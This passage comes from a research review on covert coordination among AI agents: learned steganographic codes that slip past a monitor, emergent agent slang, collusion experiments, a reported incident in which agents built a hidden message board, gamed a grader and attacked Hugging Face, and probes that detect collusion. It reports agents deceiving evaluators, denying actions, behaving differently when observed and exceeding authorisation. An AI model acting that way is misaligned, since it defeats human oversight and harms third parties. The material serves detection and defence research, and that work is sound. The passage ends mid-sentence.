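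Both agents' memory mattered, but the receiver's mattered more. Two Sol agents that kept their histories reached 95%. Clearing the receiver's history throughout the game reduced this to 25%, while clearing the sender's reduced it to 39%. The pair still did slightly better than chance without the sender's history because the sender used the same summary for one secret nearly every time, and the receiver could learn that pattern.

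The receiver does not need sophisticated reasoning to do this task. Dineen and colleagues calculated how often a simple strategy would be right against a sender that never changes its code. For each summary, the receiver tries the four secrets in random order, drops those that fail and keeps the one that succeeds. It would be right 71% of the time after eight rounds and 99% after 24. A sender that is also learning may keep changing its choices, which makes the receiver's job harder.

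### When agents write their own messages

The same strategy fails once the sender writes freely, because what the receiver learns from one message helps only if that exact wording appears again. With a trillion equally likely messages, the receiver would still guess correctly only 25% of the time after 24 rounds. To do better, it has to recognise what different messages about the same secret have in common.

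The incident-response task tests whether models form a code nobody gave them. The security company's agent writes its own summaries, which a monitor screens, and the team scores when the customer's agent blocks the malicious connection. Sol was always the receiver and the monitor. The researchers ran ten games of 60 rounds for each of five senders, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which are in the same series as Sol.

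| Sender | Final accuracy | Accuracy without the receiver's history | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

Sol and Terra established a channel in all ten of their games, and Opus in three. Luna's summaries usually passed the monitor, but the receiver still had to guess. Sonnet's accuracy is below chance because the monitor blocked 90% of its final summaries, and a blocked summary counts as a failure.

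Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models have crossed a capability threshold. Five senders from two companies are weak evidence for a general threshold, but their results vary enough to show that an assessor cannot assume one model's result holds for another, even within the same series.

The researchers also read the 320 final summaries from Sol and Terra to check whether the senders had used an obvious trick. Four spelled out the answer in the initials of their opening words, and others made claims that went beyond the public report. Removing all of these left 228 summaries. The receiver identified the malicious connection in 220 of them when it had its history and in 63 when it didn't, so small differences in faithful, ordinary sentences carried most of the signal.

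Once the code had formed, the receiver needed only a short memory to use it. With only its latest eight rounds in memory, it still identified about 96% of the findings from both Sol and Terra, and 16 rounds worked as well as all 60.

Two earlier studies suggest how much the result depends on the set-up. All seven pairs of Sol agents met the researchers' standard for a working channel when the sender had permission to signal, but only two of 20 pairs met it within 60 rounds in the study where the finding was confidential. The confidential study also used a different report, a different monitor and different feedback for the sender, so the gap can't be attributed to the confidentiality order alone. In the later incident-response games, the sender could see which connection the receiver had chosen each time, which gave it more information than success or failure alone.

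### Dialects that people can see

In September 2026, news outlets reported on a different kind of shared language. Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, had placed groups of ten agents in eight simulated worlds. The agents held roles, voted, and earned and spent a virtual currency. They began to use expressions that nobody had taught them, which Euronews reported under the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

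Many of the expressions have fairly clear meanings. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) lists "cold hands" for an independent reviewer, "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others, and "name-first" as praise for an agent that takes responsibility for a statement. Agents built on Mistral's models used "the ledger remembers" to warn one another that past behaviour would affect how others judged them. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times.

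Other messages were much harder to follow. According to *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish blog post on the study, human observers could not understand as many as 55% of the messages in the world run on Gemini, about 50% with GPT, over 40% with Claude and below 5% with Mistral. The Mistral agents repeated the best-known piece of slang thousands of times but were among the easiest to understand, so slang alone does not make messages unreadable.

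Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, argues against the dramatic headlines about Emergence's study. The study did not show that the agents had invented a whole new language or were deliberately hiding their conversations. Some messages were compressed, some used shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Emergence also ran each world only once, so differences between models could be due to chance.

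For about twenty years, Baronchelli has studied how conventions spread, using a model called the naming game. Agents meet in pairs, propose names for an object and remember what happened. Each meeting makes some names more likely in later ones, so the whole group can settle on one name without a leader or a plan. In 2015, Baronchelli and his colleague Damon Centola found the same process in groups of people, and researchers later found it in groups of language models.

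Shared expressions also save effort, because agents that remember earlier exchanges can use a short phrase in place of a full explanation. GlossoGen, an open-source platform, lets researchers deliberately put agents under pressure to be brief. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a GlossoGen scenario in which a doctor has to guide a stranger through treating an alien whose condition worsens the longer they talk. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a separate project in which agents invented compact notations for their reasoning, which people did not have to be able to read. The notations cut token use by a factor of three to six while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary written reasoning.

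Unfamiliar slang is therefore poor evidence of concealment. It has an innocent explanation, and it draws attention, while a steganographic message has to look ordinary. In the incident-response games, the summaries that carried the secret looked like routine business prose. A monitor that searched only for strange language would have flagged the simulated worlds and missed those games.

An assessor can test whether the agents' slang is a dialect or a code by giving a trusted model their full earlier conversation. If the trusted model understands the slang as well as the agents do, the slang is a dialect that an outsider can learn. A dialect can still contain a hidden signal, so the assessor should then check whether the choice of expressions varies with information the sender was told to withhold. If the trusted model remains confused, the slang may be a code, or it may be jargon that means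 nothing to the receiver either. The assessor can help distinguish the two by replacing the message and watching what the receiver does.

Dialects still make oversight harder. In SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), Satya Nitta, executive chair of Emergence, says that being able to observe agents does not mean being able to understand them. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person cannot easily take over from an agent whose earlier exchanges are unintelligible. The mix of models may matter too. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports that slang was less common where agents from different models took part.

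Readable language does not guarantee good behaviour either. In the July 2026 incident, agents on the unsanctioned message board used plain words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" as commands and claims over shared resources. Baronchelli says these conventions helped the agents organise the attack that some of them carried out on the company Hugging Face, but did not cause it.

### What the experiments leave out

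Each secret in the main experiments was one of four equally likely values, which is only 2 bits, and at 98.8% accuracy each summary carried about 1.9 bits. Agents could in principle send a longer secret in pieces, but a 128-bit secret would take at least 64 summaries, and the agents would also have to agree on how to divide it.

A code with more values takes much longer to learn from feedback alone. With K secrets and K messages, a receiver that tries the possibilities one by one needs to see each message (K + 1)/2 times on average to find its meaning. Over all K messages, that is at least K(K + 1)/2 rounds, or 10 rounds for four secrets and 2,080 for 64. Results from Dineen and colleagues fit this pattern. With 64 messages, a Sol receiver was only 3% accurate after 24 rounds when the mapping conflicted with its expectations, but it started at 94% when the mapping matched them. A large code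 is therefore more likely to come from shared expectations or training than from brief feedback.

The team was also rewarded only when the receiver acted on the finding, which the sender had been told to keep confidential. Some real tasks create the same conflict, for example when two companies' agents share a goal but one holds data that the other may not see. Many do not, and when success doesn't depend on the secret, the agents can't learn from feedback whether a signal worked. An assessor should therefore test the system with its real reward. A second test that deliberately rewards leaking shows what the same agents could learn under worse conditions.

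Both agents also kept the same partner throughout. In the games between Sonnet and Sol, a receiver given the history of a different game recovered only 33% of the secrets, compared with 65% in a matching set of games where it had its own history. In the study that permitted signalling, receivers given another game's history recovered 20%, about what guessing would give. The codes were mostly specific to the pair that developed them, so agents that rarely meet the same partner twice would have less chance to develop one. Agents that write to a shared memory might keep a convention going as partners change, but these games did not test that.

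The public report stayed the same in every round of the incident-response task, so any change in the summary could stand out to the receiver. Changing the facts would add variation unrelated to the secret, which might slow learning. Such variation did not prevent a code in the study that permitted signalling, where the report varied independently of the secret and all seven pairs succeeded. An assessor who tests real agents should let the public facts vary as they normally would and run as many rounds as a real deployment would. The assessor should also repeat the test with fresh pairs, because a single trial could easily have missed the three successes in ten Opus games.

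## Whether agents collude when they have a channel

Agents that can send hidden signals may not be inclined to use them against their operator. To study inclination separately from skill, researchers give agents a private channel, so that the agents don't have to hide their messages, and record how they use it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents built the channel themselves.

### A private channel inside a team

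In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks that software can score. In one task, the agents divide up software tickets, and each agent claims at most one. The team earns points for the tickets it covers, and loses points when an agent takes work that doesn't suit its skills or when two agents claim the same ticket. The agents discuss their plans before choosing.

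Regret, calculated from the score, is the number of points lost compared with a better choice. The team's regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. Suppose two agents with a private channel have regrets of 1 and 3 points, while the other four have regrets of 4, 4, 6 and 6. The averages are 2 and 5, so the coalition's advantage is 3 points. As a second measure, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

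In the main experiment, software picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. The control runs had the same task and prompts but only the public channel. The experiment covered 19 models and used the same ten random seeds for both conditions.

Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence of an effect, because 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time if the channel made no difference. The average rise was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The score for collusive talk rose more reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the effect mainly as attempted collusion, seen more in what agents wrote than in what they did.

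Even that description may be too strong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses the private channel to claim a high-priority job and suggest that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work, which a good colleague would also do. The AI judge's rankings also matched those of three human annotators only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.67, 0.37 and 0.42 for the judge's three sets of instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. An assessor could test this by adding a second channel that everyone can read.

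The private channel did affect the actions of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, raising its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30) over 50 pairs of runs. But the researchers had picked this model because its first ten runs showed a large effect, so the result needs a new test.

Telling the two agents to maximise their joint reward made far more difference than the channel alone. The collusion score rose by at least one point in 15 models with this instruction and in two without it. However, some agents built on the model Kimi-K2 planned to collude and then chose tickets that didn't help them, although better ones were available.

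The team's total can also conceal a successful coalition. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some agents to benefit themselves without lowering overall performance. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually came out ahead, but the hospital's overall regret stayed about normal, so an assessor who watched only that figure would have missed them.

### Agents offered an unfair advantage

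Agents on a cooperative team have little reason to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses competitive settings where collusion benefits the agents who take part. In one of its two games, four players lay cards face down and make claims about them, and only the next player may challenge a claim. Two players who secretly share their hands and agree not to challenge each other have a large advantage.

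The researchers offered an agent one of two secret tools, either a private message channel or private strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted too.

Ten of the 12 models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer kept the private access and dropped the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer included ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 16% or less among the larger open-weight models and the proprietary models.

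Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the test on four newer models, with 50 offers for each figure below.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

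A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond to different wording or a different tool. Sonnet 5 also refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, including one that could not see its decision. This means an assessor who announces the test may measure only how the model behaves when it expects to be evaluated.

It is debatable whether accepting the tool counts as collusion against an operator, because the standard offer said the tool came from the game's designer. When the researchers removed that attribution, most models still accepted the channel, but GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52% and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell to zero. The goal also affected some models' choices. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, but still accepted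 the channel every time.

The agents' later reports are stronger evidence of concealment. In cases where the newer models had accepted a neutral offer, the researchers asked them to state publicly whether they had done so. The models denied it in 72 of 456 reports, almost always when the observer could see the report but not the record. Sonnet 5 denied it every time under that condition, but it often denied accepting fair tools too. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones, and Opus 5 made no false denials. An assessor should take such facts from the system's logs instead of asking the agents.

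Zeng and Rudzicz studied actual play only with four small open-weight models. When pairs had the private channel in the card game, they challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. In nearly three quarters of their messages, they promised not to challenge their partner.

An alliance also needs two willing members. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. A model's acceptance rate can therefore be much higher than the rate at which it would collude in a mixed group.

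### High prices without messages

Agents can also reach a bad joint outcome without a private channel. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not message each other. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers found that concern about price wars was part of the reason.

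Concern about a rival's response can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 dollars a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 dollars that day, but the rival then matches the cut and both earn 6 dollars a day. The first seller gains 5 dollars once and loses 4 on every later day, so it is worse off after two days of matched prices. If each seller expects this response, both keep the price high without having agreed to anything, which economists call tacit collusion.

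Neither high prices nor worse results on the group's task therefore prove that agents have a hidden channel. An assessor can block the agents' messages and see whether the outcome changes. Prices need a separate check because a seller could put a signal in the cents, as Lampson's service did with its bill. If prices stay high after the operator rounds them all to whole dollars, a signal in the cents was not keeping them high.

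### How the July 2026 incident began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, each on its own virtual computer, but they all installed software from the same internal package store.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

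The first such note dates from May, when an agent in training left a request in the package store for a file it needed but could not get. In July, agents used folder names instead. METR traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded on 8 July that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents used the same store, so it created a folder named with a request for help. Other agents saw the request when they listed the folders and answered by creating their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

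The agents mostly tried to fool the automated grader. They had read in the test's published paper that answers counted only if found in the intended way, so they worked together to get around that check. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

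The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, mainly to look for clues about the grader. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because its version of the grader never checked how they had found the answer.

Messages from other agents could override an agent's doubts. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents refused, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

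METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board, so the 90% figure applies only to agents that were already cooperating.

### What the incident is evidence of

The incident is clear evidence of large-scale unsanctioned coordination, but not of steganography. Agents used a channel that nobody had designed for communication, divided up work, and pursued a goal that many of them recognised as outside their task.

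The folder names were abbreviated English, with labels marking questions, answers, senders and recipients. Agents started the names with "zz" so that the messages would appear at the top of their tool's folder list, which was in reverse alphabetical order. Someone trying to hide the messages would not have put them there. The agents also split files into pieces and encoded them in a standard format to fit them into folder names. METR identified at least 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them (77%), but inspected far fewer.

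On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages. A signature proves who wrote a message without hiding its contents, although Simmons's prisoners hid their messages in this kind of data.

The messages were readable, but METR's investigators often needed a lot of context to interpret them. The agents often seemed to understand very short notes at once. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This shared context could help a hidden code form, but it also explains how the agents could understand short notes without one. To argue that the messages had a second meaning, an assessor would have to show that differences in wording changed what recipients did in ways the plain meaning does not explain.

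OpenAI's staff had seen some of this activity before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found agents using the package store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The messages were readable, but this gave little protection because the people who saw them did not recognise what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

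OpenAI found that agents tried to mislead the automated grader, but found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The case is therefore a weaker example of covert collusion than its scale suggests.

The agents probably learned to communicate in part from training. OpenAI believes that they generalised from its official collaboration tool to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what a model without such training would do.

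OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, which erased the earlier messages, but judging by METR's timeline, agents in the new runs were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first recorded start. METR adds that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. In containment tests reported in October 2026, OpenAI also found communication across isolated tasks.

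### Limits of the investigations

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI for the outside inquiry. The company set the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

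The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it gave a misleading account. The records cover most but not all of the activity. METR estimates that its transcripts include a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board, and agents also exchanged some files and messages elsewhere.

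The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away after the incident. They could not repeat the test with solvable tasks, shorter budgets or no shared store, so the explanations for the agents' behaviour rest mostly on records of what happened. In a related test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. That test did not measure whether agents would still find ways to write to one another.

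## Detecting covert coordination from text and from activations

METR's investigators already knew which agents had used the message board when they read the transcripts. A detector has to find collusion in ordinary traffic without that knowledge. Anyone who logs the agents' messages can test the text, but only someone who runs the models can record their activations. An operator who uses a closed model through a company's service would have to ask that company to record them.

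### Testing the text

A statistical test compares a feature of the suspect messages, such as the frequency of certain words, with the same feature in ordinary text. Yan and colleagues note that tests of spacing, punctuation and font use can expose messages hidden in a text's formatting. A trained classifier learns which features are useful from texts with and without hidden messages. Of the five detectors in the survey that suit large language models, four fine-tune a model with LoRA and one needs only a few examples in its prompt. For both kinds of detector, someone must first produce examples with a scheme similar to the one the agents use.

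No test of the text alone can detect a perfectly secure scheme, because each text is as likely to appear with a hidden payload as without one. A rule that flags 1% of ordinary messages therefore also flags 1% of coded ones.

Real schemes often fall short of this standard. Yan and colleagues compare six schemes with security proofs. Four leave the next-token distribution unchanged at every step, but ADG and Meteor alter it, and small alterations add up over a long text. An agent that composes a hidden message without software to control the sampling has no such guarantee.

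An imperfect scheme can still be hard to detect. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to embed secrets in its answers may differ from its original version no more than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing the two versions' text would then not distinguish the secret-embedding model from one fine-tuned for a harmless purpose.

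### A language model as judge

A language model can also read the agents' conversation and judge whether they are colluding. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, using simulated games of blackjack, where a player who knows which cards have gone can bet more when the remaining ones are favourable. Before each collusive game, two agents privately agreed on a new code. During the game, one signalled the card count through its table talk, and the other adjusted its bets. In one code, a question meant a low count, a brief factual statement a neutral one and an enthusiastic remark a high one.

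The judges read 20 collusive games and 20 honest ones.

| Judge | Help it received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 | 0 |
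| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude's perfect score means that the table talk contained enough evidence to identify every collusive game, so these codes were far from perfectly secure. But Claude needed to know what kind of signalling to look for and what it looked like in this setting, and an operator facing an unknown code would know neither. The agents' bets provided separate evidence. The partner's bets correlated with the count at 0.42 on average, while the other players' correlations averaged about zero.

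Sometimes the public text contains little evidence of covert coordination. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of these episodes, some agents had secret instructions to push the worse option, and those with partners could plan in a private channel. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote.

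They compared several text monitors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the episodes without collusion. Recall, the share of collusive episodes a monitor caught, was 20% for a classifier based on word counts, 18% for a fine-tuned language model, and 10% and 25% for two judge models.

Mohsin and Rahman built a reader that used every agent's stated position in every round to find out how much evidence the public record held. It caught only 5%. They treat this as a ceiling for text monitors, but the word-count classifier did better, so the tone or phrasing must have contained evidence that the positions did not. Attempts without any public argument mostly failed and made up only 19% of the successful ones, so the cases that a text monitor misses for lack of evidence are often those where the committee resisted anyway.

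### Turning activations into a score

Activations might reveal collusion that the agents never mention in public. To test this, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark whose training part has 50 scenarios for a committee of four agents. In one scenario, the committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. Each scenario runs once with four honest agents and once with two agents instructed to collude and given a private channel for planning. The researchers kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for their target and the pair showed signs of coordinating.

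They trained the probe as follows.

1. Software records each agent's activations at the last token of its public message, in five layers near the middle of the model.
2. The researchers label the activations "colluder" or "honest", according to the agent's role.
3. Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, finds a direction **d** along which colluders' activations tend to lie further than honest agents' do.
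4. For a new agent with activations **z**, the score is the dot product s = **z** · **d**.

If an agent had only two activations, with values 2 and 1, and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), its score would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

### Combining scores when the group is unknown

A monitor with one score per agent still has to determine whether some agents are colluding, usually without information about which ones or how many. Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.0. The simplest rule takes the highest score, 3.0. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6, but this assumes exactly two colluders.

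Mohsin and Rahman avoid that assumption with a scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease on a map. For every possible group C it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/c + 1/r)

where c is the number of agents in C and r the number outside it. The denominator allows for the fact that averages over few agents vary more by chance. In the example, the best group of one gives 1.7, the best group of two 2.6 and the best group of three 1.7, so the scan picks the top two. For any given size, the best group is always the highest-scoring agents. With 20 agents the scan therefore needs to check only 19 groups instead of about a million.

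If the monitor knew exactly which agents would collude and how their scores would change, the best possible test would compare how probable the observed scores are with and without collusion. Rose and colleagues report that nobody has shown any single test to be best in every case when the group is unknown, and they think such a test probably doesn't exist.

The best test depends on how many scores change and by how much. Suppose a monitor has 100 scores that normally vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If collusion raises one score by 6, the maximum will stand out, but the average will rise by only 0.06, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.1. If collusion instead raises every score by 0.4, the average will rise by four of its standard deviations, and the maximum by about one of its own.

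Checking after every round creates another problem, because each check is a new chance of a false alarm. A sequential test limits this risk by keeping a running total of the evidence for collusion. The total starts at 1, and after each round the monitor multiplies it by how many times more probable the new scores are with collusion than without. When nobody is colluding, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the alarm is set at 100, seven rounds that each double the total would trigger it by bringing the total to 128. Rose and colleagues describe how to build such a test but leave large-scale trials to later work.

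### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues trained probes for four open-weight models on the committee scenarios, then applied them without retraining to the card game and to six other kinds of task. Those six included code reviews in which one agent hides a security flaw and a partner approves the code, and news articles that two journalists gradually slant.

On the card game, the best of five ways of combining the activations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model. However, the researchers chose the best method using the test results, and it differed between models. Measuring how similar the agents' activations were to one another scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS-20B, the highest of the five methods, but 0.76 on a DeepSeek model, the lowest. The top-two rule scored 0.40 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is worse than guessing. An operator has to choose a method before knowing the answers, so the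 0.99 to 1.00 overstates how well detection would work in practice.

Detection was harder on the other tasks, where the best average AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest of the four, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding honest agents also made detection harder. When the group grew from four agents to eight, with two colluders among them, the best score for Qwen3-32B on these tasks fell from 0.88 to about 0.64, though it stayed near 1.00 on the card game.

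All these colluders had been told to collude. To test for uninstructed collusion, the researchers used a task in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault keeps them from sending enough information to check it. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, and a judge model found only two cases where an agent put this into words. The best of five detection methods, a classifier trained on all the agents' activations together, reached an AUROC of 0.73, while three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged poorly. A second test imitated the message board of the July 2026 incident, but only four agents posted a solution, too few to support a conclusion.

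### The instruction or the decision

NARCBench's colluders differ from its honest agents both in having an instruction to collude and in following it, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction alone. Rose and colleagues varied the instruction's wording and gave all agents the same final request, but the instruction was still in each colluder's context window when they recorded the colluder's activations. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed. Neither half had the instruction, so this result does not rule out that the collusion probe detects only the instruction.

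Mohsin and Rahman tested the explanation by adding agents that got the colluders' full brief and private invitation, plus one sentence saying that they had decided not to go along. In private, these agents declined in 681 of 706 replies.

A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. AcMAS, another published detector, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

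They then trained a stronger probe with refusers and other innocent groups among its negative examples. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the probe could have been responding only to the one sentence about refusing. To check, the researchers removed the instruction and the private conversation from the context and recorded the activations for the same messages again, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

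The same check lowered the score from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code-review task and on two other models, so most but not all of the signal came from the instruction. The probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which colluders had the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 5% for refusers.

Measuring after the vote can also inflate scores. If success means that every colluder voted for the target, the votes themselves reveal it. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. The two judge models' scores fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman say NARCBench's committee runs have this problem too. Rose and colleagues' account is unclear about this, since it mentions activations from the three discussion rounds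 in one place and from the final vote in another.

### Evidence that a decision is still readable

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman added a sentence to the collusion instruction telling agents that the choice was theirs. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Since all of them had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate joiners from refusers could not rely on the instruction. On the original colluders and refusers with the instruction removed, this probe had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

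This is evidence that activations reflect the decision, but the probe is a weak detector. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help, and the worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed to something honest.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the goal into the model's weights, so no prompt mentioned collusion. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on the replies of honest agents that had also coordinated in private. In a pilot, agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, and the honest copies never did. The stronger of the earlier probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

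The probe was trained only on agents with instructions, so it must respond to something more than the presence of an instruction. It might still be detecting traces of the colluders' style, because the two copies were trained on different text. The test covered only ten scenarios. At the threshold set on earlier data, the probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of those with the unmodified model.

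The direction the probe found seems to affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers erased it from colluders' activations during text generation, collusion succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction made almost no difference. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, which suggests that the direction reflects an active goal more than the choice to pursue that goal.

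A probe that responds to instructions is still useful when an attacker may have planted a collusion instruction where the operator cannot see it. An operator who can read every prompt would find the instruction without a probe.

### Probes that look for the payload

The probes described so far test for an intention to collude. Westphal and colleagues (June 2026) looked for the hidden message instead. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to take a 32-bit secret from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking text. They then used a probe to try to reconstruct a numerical representation of the secret from a model's activations. If the probe works much better on the fine-tuned model than on the unmodified one, the fine-tuned model is probably carrying the secret forward to use it.

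The team flagged a model only if the reconstruction was unusually good in every layer they checked, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. A linear probe and a probe based on a small neural network each flagged four of the five models, and together they flagged all five. But an assessor who acts on a flag from either probe could get false alarms up to 10% of the time.

After further training, neither kind of probe flagged any of the five models on varied prompts. Both kinds detected all five again when the team used prompts that shared one sentence template. A negative result on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

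This method suits an inspection before deployment better than live monitoring. The assessor needs the original model for comparison and must know the secrets in the test prompts. The method also tests for a particular kind of secret, so a model that hides something else could pass.

### What an alert is worth

Collusion is probably rare in ordinary traffic, and this changes what an alert means. Let π be the share of episodes that are collusive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are correct is

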